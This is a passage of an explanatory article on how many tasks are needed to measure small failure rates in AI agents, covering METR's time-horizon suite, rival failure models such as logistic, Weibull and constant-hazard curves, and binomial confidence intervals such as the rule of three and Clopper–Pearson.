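# How many tasks it takes to measure small failure rates in AI agents

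## What is a small failure rate, and why does it matter for AI agents?

An AI agent's failure rate is the probability that it fails a task drawn from a stated population of tasks. On hard tasks the rate is large, and a few dozen attempts give a usable estimate. On easy tasks the rate may be one in a hundred, one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, and these are hard to tell apart because almost every attempt succeeds in all three cases. Leading agents now succeed on almost every attempt at many of the easy tasks that researchers use to test them.

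An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions with tools, such as opening a file, running a command, reading the error message and then editing the file. Testers set up an agent by connecting an AI system such as GPT-5 or Claude to a scaffold, which is software that supplies the tools and manages the exchange. A task consists of written instructions, usually some starting materials such as code or data, and a rule for scoring the outcome. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, and it ends as a pass or a fail. Some scoring rules instead produce a number between 0 and 1. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) chose by hand the score that would count as a success on those tasks. A task suite is a fixed collection of tasks with their scoring rules.

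Tasks in the suite that Kwa and colleagues assembled vary widely in how long they take a person. One is a multiple-choice question about which of the files run.sh, run.txt, run.py and run.md is a shell script, and it takes about three seconds. Another takes a skilled programmer about eight hours. The agent must speed up a Python program that tests financial trades against past data, with a target of thirty times faster, by writing custom code for a graphics processor without breaking any of the program's functions.

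A failure rate means little unless we know which tasks it covers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes the use of coding agents inside the company, reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its AI to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam used company data to estimate that agents reach 80% success only on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Failures on these tasks are common and easy to count. Very small failure rates are plausible for a narrower set of tasks that are short and self-contained, with clear instructions and a checkable result.

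### Human time and the time horizon

To study how failure depends on difficulty, researchers need to rank tasks from easy to hard. A common measure of difficulty is human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks where it has no reliable measurement. The professionals have little background on the task, like a new hire or a freelancer, so they probably take longer than someone who already knows the project.

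METR uses human time to calculate its best-known statistic, the time horizon. It plots an agent's results against the human time of each task and fits an S-shaped logistic curve through them. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate equals a chosen level. If the curve crosses 50% at two hours, the agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours. The time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the agent may finish them several times faster than a person would.

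An agent can pass some tasks at its 50% horizon consistently and fail others of the same length consistently. METR gives the example of an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, this agent passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

Measurements of human time are also uncertain. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through METR's calculations in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. The doubling time of the horizons hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

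### METR's task suite

Much of the argument about small failure rates concerns data from METR's task suite, which originally had 170 tasks from three sources. Sixty-six came from SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) and are single-step questions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97 came from HCAST, which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, and these take a person between one minute and about 30 hours. The other seven came from RE-Bench and are open-ended machine-learning research problems that take an expert about eight hours each. Kwa and colleagues also sorted the tasks into families of similar tasks, on which results tend to agree. The HCAST tasks fell into 46 families and the SWAA tasks into only five.

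METR later added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53 others, bringing the total to 228, of which at least 155 must come from HCAST. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. METR runs an agent six times on each task, while Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs. Either way, an evaluation produces more than a thousand runs on 228 distinct tasks.

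The suite has too few hard tasks to measure the most capable agents precisely. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the agent solved some of the hardest tasks available, leaving few that could show its upper limit. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

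METR responded on 20 November 2026 by publishing new evaluations by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the best agents can now finish tasks that take people about a working week. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. The added tasks help to locate the upper limit of an agent's ability, but week-long tasks add almost nothing to an estimate of how often the same agent fails a one-minute task.

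### Why the gap between 99% and 99.9% matters

Suppose a company has an agent handle 1,000 routine refund requests a day. At a success rate of 99%, the agent gets ten wrong every day; at 99.9%, one a day; and at 99.99%, one every ten days. On a test of 50 requests, agents with these three success rates would probably look much the same, with no failures or perhaps one. Unless the mistakes are obvious, someone has to check all 1,000 requests each day to find them. That may be worth the expense to catch ten errors a day, but it is much harder to justify for one every ten days.

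Small failure rates also add up over long jobs. If a job requires 100 easy steps, each step fails independently, and any failure ruins the job, then an agent with a 1% failure rate per step finishes the job 37% of the time. With a rate of 0.1%, it finishes 90% of the time. Real agents do better than this when they catch and repair their own errors, and Kwa and colleagues attribute part of the growth in time horizons to that ability. Even so, whether an agent can be left alone with a long series of simple steps depends heavily on its failure rate per step, which most test results don't measure precisely.

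A 50% time horizon is little help here. The critic Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complained that a chart of 50% success does not address reliable performance at all, and that data at 95% or 99% are missing. The arithmetic of the logistic curve supports him on this point. The curve has two parameters, the 50% horizon h and a slope β. For a task with human time t, the probability of success p satisfies

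ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

The left-hand side is the log odds of success, which rises by β each time human time halves. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the average slope on the original suite as roughly 0.6, so each doubling of human time multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For example, three imaginary agents might each have a 50% horizon of 512 minutes (about eight and a half hours) and a slope at or near that average. Their predicted failure rates on a one-minute task, nine doublings below the horizon, are as follows.

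| Slope β | Failure rate on a one-minute task | Expected failures in 1,000 such tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 in 38 | 27 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 222 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 1,340 | 0.7 |

All three agents have the same 50% horizon, yet the first fails about 36 times as often as the third. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which help determine the curve's slope. But the slope reliably predicts failure rates on one-minute tasks only if the curve keeps its shape down to tasks that short. Other failure models, which are formulas linking failure rate to the time a task takes a human, give different answers for those tasks.

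Some evidence already counts against a simple extrapolation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. The difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose fairly steadily outside that range. A logistic curve treats the nearly four doublings in that range like any others, so its predictions for very short tasks could be noticeably wrong even when its 50% point is accurate.

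The natural remedy would be to measure a 99% horizon directly. METR has declined to report one, saying that it would require many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that the result would depend much more on methodological choices and any broken tasks in the suite. For example, the middle agent in the table has a slope of 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 512 minutes, so its 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes and its 99.9% horizon about ten seconds. METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. It may well be right about the rate of growth, but the company with the refund requests needs to know how long those horizons are, which the growth rate alone doesn't determine.

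### Trials, power and false positives

Two bent coins can illustrate the statistical difficulty. One lands tails once in 100 tosses on average, and the other once in 1,000. A tester receives one without knowing which, tosses it 100 times, and reports that it is the worse coin if any toss lands tails.

If the tester has the worse coin, the chance of seeing at least one tail is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the power of the test, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size when the difference exists. If the tester has the better coin, the chance of seeing at least one tail, and so making the wrong report, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. This is the false-positive rate, the probability that a test reports a difference when there is none. A good test has high power and a low false-positive rate, and this one is not very good on either measure. Tossing the coin more times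 and suitably raising the number of tails required would improve both figures.

The calculation assumes that trials are independent, as coin tosses are, so the result of one gives no information about the result of another. Agent runs are often not independent, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again and may well fail similar tasks. A hundred runs can therefore provide much less information than a hundred tosses.

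The SWAA tasks are the easiest part of METR's suite, and there are 66 of them. If their results were independent, which is a generous assumption because the tasks belong to five families, an agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 66 about 52% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% would do so about 94% of the time. A perfect score is therefore consistent with both rates, and it would be even more likely at a rate of 0.01%. The remaining question is how much data, from how many independent tasks, would reveal which rate is true.

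## What do the rival models predict for very easy tasks?

METR's suite has so few easy tasks that estimates of how often agents fail them come from failure models fitted to results on the whole suite. For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the three main models can predict failure rates on one-minute tasks of about 1 in 200 (logistic), 1 in 870 (constant-hazard) and 1 in 67 (Weibull).

### The logistic curve

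Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of the paper that introduced the suite, took the logistic curve from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for analysing exams. In that theory, a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Statisticians usually estimate both from the answers. METR instead equates difficulty with the logarithm of human time, which turns an agent's ability into a length of time, the 50% horizon h. The probability F that the agent fails a task of human time t is then

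F(t) = (t/h)^β / (1 + (t/h)^β)

This is the earlier log-odds formula rearranged, but the slope β is now measured per unit of natural logarithm instead of per doubling. The average slope of 0.6 per doubling therefore becomes 0.6 / ln 2, or about 0.87.

Item response theory uses the logistic curve for convenience, but doesn't explain why agents should follow it. Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a possible reason. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating for contests such as chess, in which a player's odds of winning equal the ratio of their score to their opponent's. Hilton assumes that a longer task is more likely to contain an unusually hard step, and that an agent passes if it can do the hardest step.

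The formula comes from drawing n random numbers for the task, with n proportional to its human time, and m for the agent, with m set by its ability. The agent passes if its highest number beats the task's highest. All n + m numbers come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the agent passes with probability m / (n + m). In terms of human time, this is h / (h + t), a logistic curve with β exactly 1.

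Hilton checked this prediction by running METR's code on 14 agents. The slopes ranged from 0.71 for GPT-2 to 1.13 for a version of GPT-3.5, and most were a little below 1. Errors in the human times would lower the slopes in this way, because they flatten a fitted curve. Hilton also acknowledged that agents sometimes fail on steps easier than the hardest one, which is a weakness in the contest model. Such failures may be the main kind on very easy tasks, where no step is hard.

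### Constant and falling hazard rates

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, started from the opposite idea. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and failing any one of them fails the task. Suppose also that the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far, stays the same throughout. The chance of success then halves with every additional h of human time, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

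F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/h)

Under the formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The formula has a single parameter, so the 50% horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Ord compared the predicted 80% horizon with METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best agent, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon was 0.25. The formula predicts 0.32, and the difference is within the margin of error.

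The formula predicted people's success rates less accurately. People succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which under a constant hazard rate would mean 6% success on 12-hour tasks. Their actual rate was above 20%.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This is the standard next step in survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It adds a parameter κ that lets the hazard rate change as a task goes on:

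F(t) = 1 − exp(−ln 2 × (t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's, while a κ below 1 means the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. For example, with κ at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of ten hours, the hazard rate one minute into a task is about 13 times the rate at ten hours. A falling rate makes sense if agents mostly go wrong early, by misunderstanding the task, and rarely fail once they have understood it.

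Hamilton's κ was below 1 for every agent, so Ord gave up the constant-hazard model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because every agent departed from a constant rate in the same direction. A better fit alone would not have been enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Most agents had a κ of around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for humans. κ hardly changed as agents improved, so the growth in time horizons came from a lower hazard rate at every stage of a task.

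### The easy end of each curve

When t is much shorter than h, the denominator of the logistic formula is close to 1. Since 1 − exp(−x) is also close to x for small x, the formulas simplify to the following approximations.

| Failure model | Failure rate on very short tasks | Effect of making the task ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | ln 2 × t/h | Divides failures by 10 |
| Logistic | (t/h)^β | Divides failures by 10^β |
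| Weibull | ln 2 × (t/h)^κ | Divides failures by 10^κ |

For very easy tasks, all three models predict a power law, meaning that the failure rate is proportional to human time raised to some power. This makes it hard to choose between the logistic and Weibull models by testing agents on short tasks alone. For example, a Weibull curve with κ at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 10 hours gives almost exactly the same failure rates on every short task as a logistic curve with β at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 18.4 hours. The two separate only on longer tasks: at ten hours of human time, the Weibull failure rate is 50% and the logistic rate is 41%. Distinguishing them therefore requires results from the same agent on both easy and moderately difficult tasks. The constant-hazard model is easier to test because its power is fixed at 1, so failures should fall tenfold when tasks become ten times shorter. If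 they fell only fourfold, short tasks alone would rule it out.

To see how far the models diverge on very easy tasks, suppose all three have a 50% horizon of ten hours and κ is 0.6. For a fair comparison, the logistic curve should be as steep as the Weibull curve at the 50% point. On a scale of log human time, the Weibull curve's slope there is κ × ln 2 / 2 and the logistic curve's is β/4. They are equal when β = 2 × ln 2 × κ, or about 0.83, which is close to METR's average.

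| Human time of task | Constant hazard | Logistic (β = 0.83) | Weibull (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.02% | 0.11% | 0.51% |
| 1 minute | 0.12% | 0.49% | 1.5% |
| 10 minutes | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| 1 hour | 6.7% | 13% | 16% |
| 5 hours | 29% | 36% | 37% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20 hours | 75% | 64% | 65% |
| **99% horizon** | 8.7 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 31 seconds |

For tasks between 5 and 20 hours long, the logistic and Weibull failure rates differ by at most about one percentage point, which is too little for any existing suite to detect. They differ threefold on one-minute tasks and more than fourfold on ten-second tasks. The constant-hazard curve is steeper than the other two, so its failure rates already differ noticeably from theirs at 5 and 20 hours. Hilton's contest model, with β at 1, gives a failure rate of 0.17% on one-minute tasks. This is close to the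 constant-hazard figure, even though Hilton attributed failure to the hardest step and Ord attributed it to all the steps equally.

The models also differ on how dividing up work affects the risk of failure. Under a constant hazard rate, ten separate one-minute tasks carry the same total risk as one ten-minute task, about 1.1%. Under the Weibull model, the ten-minute task fails 5.8% of the time, but at least one of the ten short tasks fails 14% of the time if their results are independent. The short tasks carry more total risk because the hazard rate is highest at the start of each task.

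Ord's published comparison puts the Weibull 99% horizon at one-twentieth of the logistic one. The gap is smaller in the example, where the Weibull horizon of 31 seconds is between a fourth and a fifth of the logistic horizon of 2.4 minutes. The ratio depends on the fitted slopes, and a factor of 20 would require β to be about 1.13 if κ is 0.6, or κ to be about 0.5 if β is 0.83. Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the gap by 10^(1/κ − 1/β), which is 2.9 in the example, so the two 99.9% horizons differ by a factor of 13. Hamilton gave ratios of ten and a hundred but labelled both with a 99.9% success rate, so at least one label must be wrong.

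### Failure floors and thick tails

In all three models, the failure rate approaches zero as tasks get shorter. But real agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial, and in a March 2026 research note METR tried several curves that allow for this. One multiplies the logistic success rate by 0.995, so that an agent fails at least 0.5% of tasks, however short they are. METR based the 0.5% figure loosely on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. It noted that it had not considered the exact value carefully.

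Adding even this small a floor to the logistic curve in the ten-hour example doubles the failure rate on one-minute tasks to 1% and shortens the 99% horizon from 2.4 minutes to about one minute. The agent no longer has a 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed that often. Unlike the power laws, a floor can show up in results from short tasks alone, because the failure rate stops falling as the tasks get shorter.

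METR also tried a curve based on the Cauchy distribution, which has very thick tails:

F(t) = 1/2 − arctan(β × ln(h/t)) / π

On this curve, the failure rate falls extremely slowly as tasks get shorter. If the curve has the same 50% horizon as the others and the same steepness at that point, it gives a failure rate of 7.5% on one-minute tasks and a 99% horizon of far less than a billionth of a second, which is too short to take literally. The curve is useful for reducing the influence of a few surprising failures on the estimated 50% horizon, but it is a poor guide to how often agents fail easy tasks.

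### How well the curves fit

Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves and found that each was the better fit for seven agents. An analysis that combined the agents slightly favoured the logistic. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he thought it more plausible before seeing the data, but he called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

In a stricter test, METR left out one agent's results on one task family, fitted each curve to the agent's remaining results, and measured how well the curve predicted the missing ones. It repeated this for every family and agent. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all agents predicted best. METR's usual logistic curve, the version with a floor and the Weibull curve all did about equally well. Nguyen and Fithian later reanalyzed METR's data and also found that the shared slope did better than separate slopes, on 11 of 12 measures. Letting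 the curve bend to follow the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes improved the predictions further.

These tests reveal little about how well the models predict failure on very easy tasks, because errors on those tasks barely affect the score. Suppose an agent fails 1.5% of one-minute tasks and a model predicts 0.5%. That adds only 0.0001 to the average squared error on those tasks. An error of ten percentage points on tasks of medium difficulty adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A model can therefore score best overall even if its predicted failure rate for easy tasks is off by a factor of three.

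People fail easy tasks often enough to provide a small check on the two models. Kwa and colleagues recorded 249 human attempts at the SWAA tasks, 13 of which (5%) failed. They estimated the human 50% horizon at about an hour and a half. With that horizon and the slopes that Hamilton and Hilton found for humans, the Weibull model predicts a failure rate of 6.5% on a ten-second task, and the logistic model predicts 2.9%. The Weibull prediction is closer to the observed rate, but 13 failures on tasks of 1 to 30 seconds are too few to decide between the models, and agents may not fail the way people do.

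Predicted failure rates on very easy tasks depend heavily on whether the model gives all agents the same slope. With a shared slope, an agent with a longer 50% horizon always has a lower predicted failure rate on these tasks. With separate slopes the order can reverse, as it does in the fits to METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro had a 50% horizon of 218 minutes and a slope of about 1.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 664 minutes and a slope of about 0.6. The logistic formula therefore predicts a failure rate on one-minute tasks of 0.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.9% for Opus 4.6, despite Opus 4.6's longer horizon.

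An experiment by METR suggests that Opus 4.6's shallow slope is largely due to its failures on tasks under 15 minutes. METR changed all of these failures into successes and fitted the curve again. Although this made the agent's record strictly better, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. By the logistic formula, these changes imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9 and that the predicted failure rate on one-minute tasks fell from about 2% to about 0.3%.

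The horizon falls because the fitting method heavily penalises unexpected failures. It chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and the penalty for each failure is the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. The penalty is 6.9 for a failure with a predicted probability of 1 in 1,000, and 3.9 for one with a probability of 1 in 50. A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can therefore make a flatter curve the best fit. Few difficult tasks constrain the curve, so when it flattens it also reaches 50% at a longer human time. Opus 4.6 was the agent closest to the limit of the suite, and the only one whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this experiment.

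Estimates differ by large factors even at 80% success, where failures are far more common than on very easy tasks. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, used a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Moss estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but 0.8 minutes for tasks picked at random, because the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it.

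Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's curve already reflects this variation because METR fits it to all the tasks of each length. Barry had built a similar statistical model, and its 80% horizons for recent agents were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss had overstated the variation by including tasks whose human times were only estimates. Overstating the variation would also distort predictions for easy tasks, because a modest number of unusually hard ones could account for most failures.

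### Does the hazard rate really fall?

Ord's preference for the Weibull model depends partly on the idea that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Zhao showed that fitted curves cannot establish this. Suppose each task has a constant hazard rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The high-rate tasks account for most early failures, so the average hazard rate over all tasks appears to fall. This can produce any Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less and any logistic curve with β of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated such tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53, lower than most of the values from real agents. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

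Zhao then compared repeated runs on the same task. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, an agent's runs on any one task will tend to all succeed or all fail, and the amount of agreement indicates how much of the apparent fall in the hazard rate comes from differences between tasks. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any agent in METR's two public datasets. For the five most capable agents in the older dataset, the results suggested that the rate rises during a task. In the newer dataset, the result depended on whether the human times were measured or estimated.

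These findings rest on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. One is that runs on the same task are independent after accounting for its difficulty. Another is that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one, which is doubtful when the two tasks are otherwise unrelated.

Zhao's argument weakens one reason for favouring the Weibull model, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions are wrong. A failure rate of 1.5% on one-minute tasks could come from a high hazard rate at the start of every task, or from a minority of tasks that are much harder for the agent than for people. A company that gives an agent a random selection of such tasks would see the same number of failures either way. We can only tell whether the rate is nearer 0.5% or 1.5% by counting failures on easy tasks. For failure rates around 0.01%, Hamilton thought a comparison would need at least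 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

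## How many tasks show that a failure rate is below a given level?

To show that an agent fails fewer than 1% of one-minute tasks, a tester needs at least 299 such tasks, and the agent must pass every one. The minimum is 2,995 tasks for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. Hamilton suggested 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. An agent that passed them all could still have a failure rate as high as 0.03% with 10,000 tasks, or 0.015% with 20,000. These figures assume that the tasks are drawn at random from the population of interest, that their results are independent and that the scoring is correct.

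### No failures in n tasks

An agent with a failure rate of p passes n independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester chooses n so that an agent at the level in question would rarely do this. The usual limit is 5%, which gives

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

When p is 1%, the right-hand side is 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tasks. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. If the agent has no failures in n tasks, the upper limit on its failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

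Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the rule in medicine with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells one of their examples. Radiologists give a new contrast dye to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives an upper limit of 3/167, or 1.8%, while the old dye is known to cause such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The result therefore can't rule out that the new dye is 12 times as dangerous as the old one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded other surgeons of the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), at a time when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths.

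Some papers use a stricter limit. An ordinary 95% confidence interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.025, and showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 368 tasks instead of 299. *Detecting a single event*, by Bland, uses this limit and gives a rounded figure of 350 cases. A tester who only wants to show that a rate is below some level can reasonably allow the whole 5% chance of error at the upper end.

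### Allowing one or two failures

A single failure ends the 299-task test, which is harsh on a good agent. The tester can instead decide beforehand to accept up to c failures and use more tasks. The probability that an agent at level p fails c tasks or fewer must again be at most 5%:

Σ (from k = 0 to c) of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ ≤ 0.05

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n tasks the agent fails. For small p, the solution is n ≈ 4.7/p if one failure is allowed and n ≈ 6.3/p if two are.

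| Level to rule out | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

The tester has to choose a column before seeing any results. Suppose the tester plans on 299 tasks, extends the test to 473 after one failure, and extends it again to 628 after a second. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% then has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 9%.

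The same sum gives an interval for any number of failures the tester observes. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. If x of n tasks fail, the upper end of their 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower end is the rate at which x or more failures would have that probability. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial probabilities without approximating them.

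Exact intervals for rare failures are wide. One failure in 300 tasks gives an interval from 0.008% to 1.84%, so the highest plausible rate is more than 200 times the lowest. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts produced a harmful response. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt.

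*Understanding P-values and confidence intervals*, a textbook chapter by Newman and Kohn (2019), gives a shortcut for calculating the upper limit mentally. For 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 observed events, the upper limit is 3, 5, 7, 9 or 10 divided by the number of trials. The list mixes two conventions, since the 3 is calculated with all of the 5% at the upper end and the other numbers with only half of it there. This is why the second number is 5 rather than the 4.7 in the table above.

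### Why ordinary error bars fail

Most published error bars on AI test results come from the normal approximation, which treats the observed failure rate p̂ as if chance errors in it followed a bell curve. The 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

If the agent fails no tasks, p̂ and the square root are both 0, so the interval has no width. Taken literally, this interval means that the agent never fails, and it is the same after 3 tasks as after 3,000. In medicine, *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (Jovanovic and Zalenski, 1997) noted that approximate methods cannot be applied when there are no adverse events, and that studies commonly leave the interval out.

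The bootstrap has the same defect. It draws many new samples at random from the observed results, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates as the interval. If every observed result is a pass, every new sample contains only passes, so the estimates have no spread. METR (2026) computes confidence intervals for its time horizons with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks, then attempts. This is workable for a 50% horizon because agents fail many of the longer tasks. But resampling cannot produce a kind of failure that is missing from the data, so the method would greatly understate the uncertainty about easy tasks that an agent always passed.

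Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, show that this happens with real results. One of their examples is a LangChain test in which an agent spells out strings of letters using 26 tools, one for each letter. The test has 20 questions, and some of the normal-approximation intervals had zero width while others extended past 100%. An agent with a perfect score on 20 independent questions could still have a failure rate of 14%.

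To measure the problem more generally, they drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each at several test sizes. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This average understates the problem for small failure rates, because most of the success rates were far from 0 and 1. If the true failure rate is 1%, 37% of 100-task tests have no failures, and if it is 0.1%, 90% have none. When a test has no failures, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate.

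The approximation is still inaccurate after one failure. With one failure in 300 tasks, the formula gives an interval from −0.32% to 0.99%. The negative lower limit is obviously wrong, but the upper limit is more dangerous because a tester could conclude that the rate has been shown to be below 1%, when the exact upper limit is 1.84%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is based on the bell curve but never has zero width. They prefer both to the exact interval, which tends to be wider than necessary. Their advice is good for reporting an ordinary score, but the exact interval is safer for showing that a rate is below a fixed level, because it guarantees at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing an agent. With a Wilson limit that puts the whole 5% at the upper end, 268 tasks without a failure would be enough to show a rate below 1%, but an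 agent that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 6.8% chance of completing all 268 without a failure.

### Agents only slightly better than the level

The 299-task test rarely accepts an agent that fails too often, but it often rejects one that is good enough but not perfect. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% level, passes all 299 tasks only 22% of the time. An agent with a rate of 0.1% does so 74% of the time. These percentages are the test's power at each rate. Allowing one or two failures increases the power, as the table shows for a level of 1%.

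| True failure rate | No failures in 299 | At most 1 in 473 | At most 2 in 628 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

To have an 80% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure, an agent needs a true failure rate of about 0.07%, or one-thirteenth of the 1% level. If two failures are allowed in 628 tasks, a true rate of a quarter of the level is enough. An agent at half the level would need a test of about 1,940 tasks, with up to 12 failures allowed, for a similar chance. These ratios are almost the same for other levels. For example, when the level is 0.1%, an agent with a true rate of 0.05% has a 22% chance of completing the required 2,995 tasks without a failure, the same chance that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% has on 299 tasks.

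If the logistic curve is right, the agent in the earlier example, which has a 50% horizon of ten hours, fails 0.49% of one-minute tasks. That rate is below 1%, but a tester with 299 tasks would usually be unable to show it.

Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that an agent's failure rate is above the level. The probability of failing exactly one of 299 tasks is 34% if the true rate is 0.5% and 15% if it is 1%, so this result favours the lower rate by more than two to one. It means only that the test has not established a rate below 1%.

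### How much a clean result should change our minds

An agent with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing 299 tasks without a failure. This does not mean that an agent that passes them all has a 95% probability of having a failure rate below 1%. That probability also depends on what the tester believed beforehand and on which other failure rates are plausible.

Kaur applied the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers send an AI system prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, and counted each harmful answer as a failure. If a system gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known test set, the upper limit on its rate is 0.57%, which rules out a rate of 1%. But a system with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers 59% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.01% would do so 95% of the time. Seven of the eight test suites in the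 comparison had at least the 299 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 1%. The largest had 2,100, too few to rule out 0.1%.

Kaur also considered a more demanding standard, based on how far a clean result shifts the odds between two rates. If the rates are p and p/2, a clean result on n tasks multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))ⁿ

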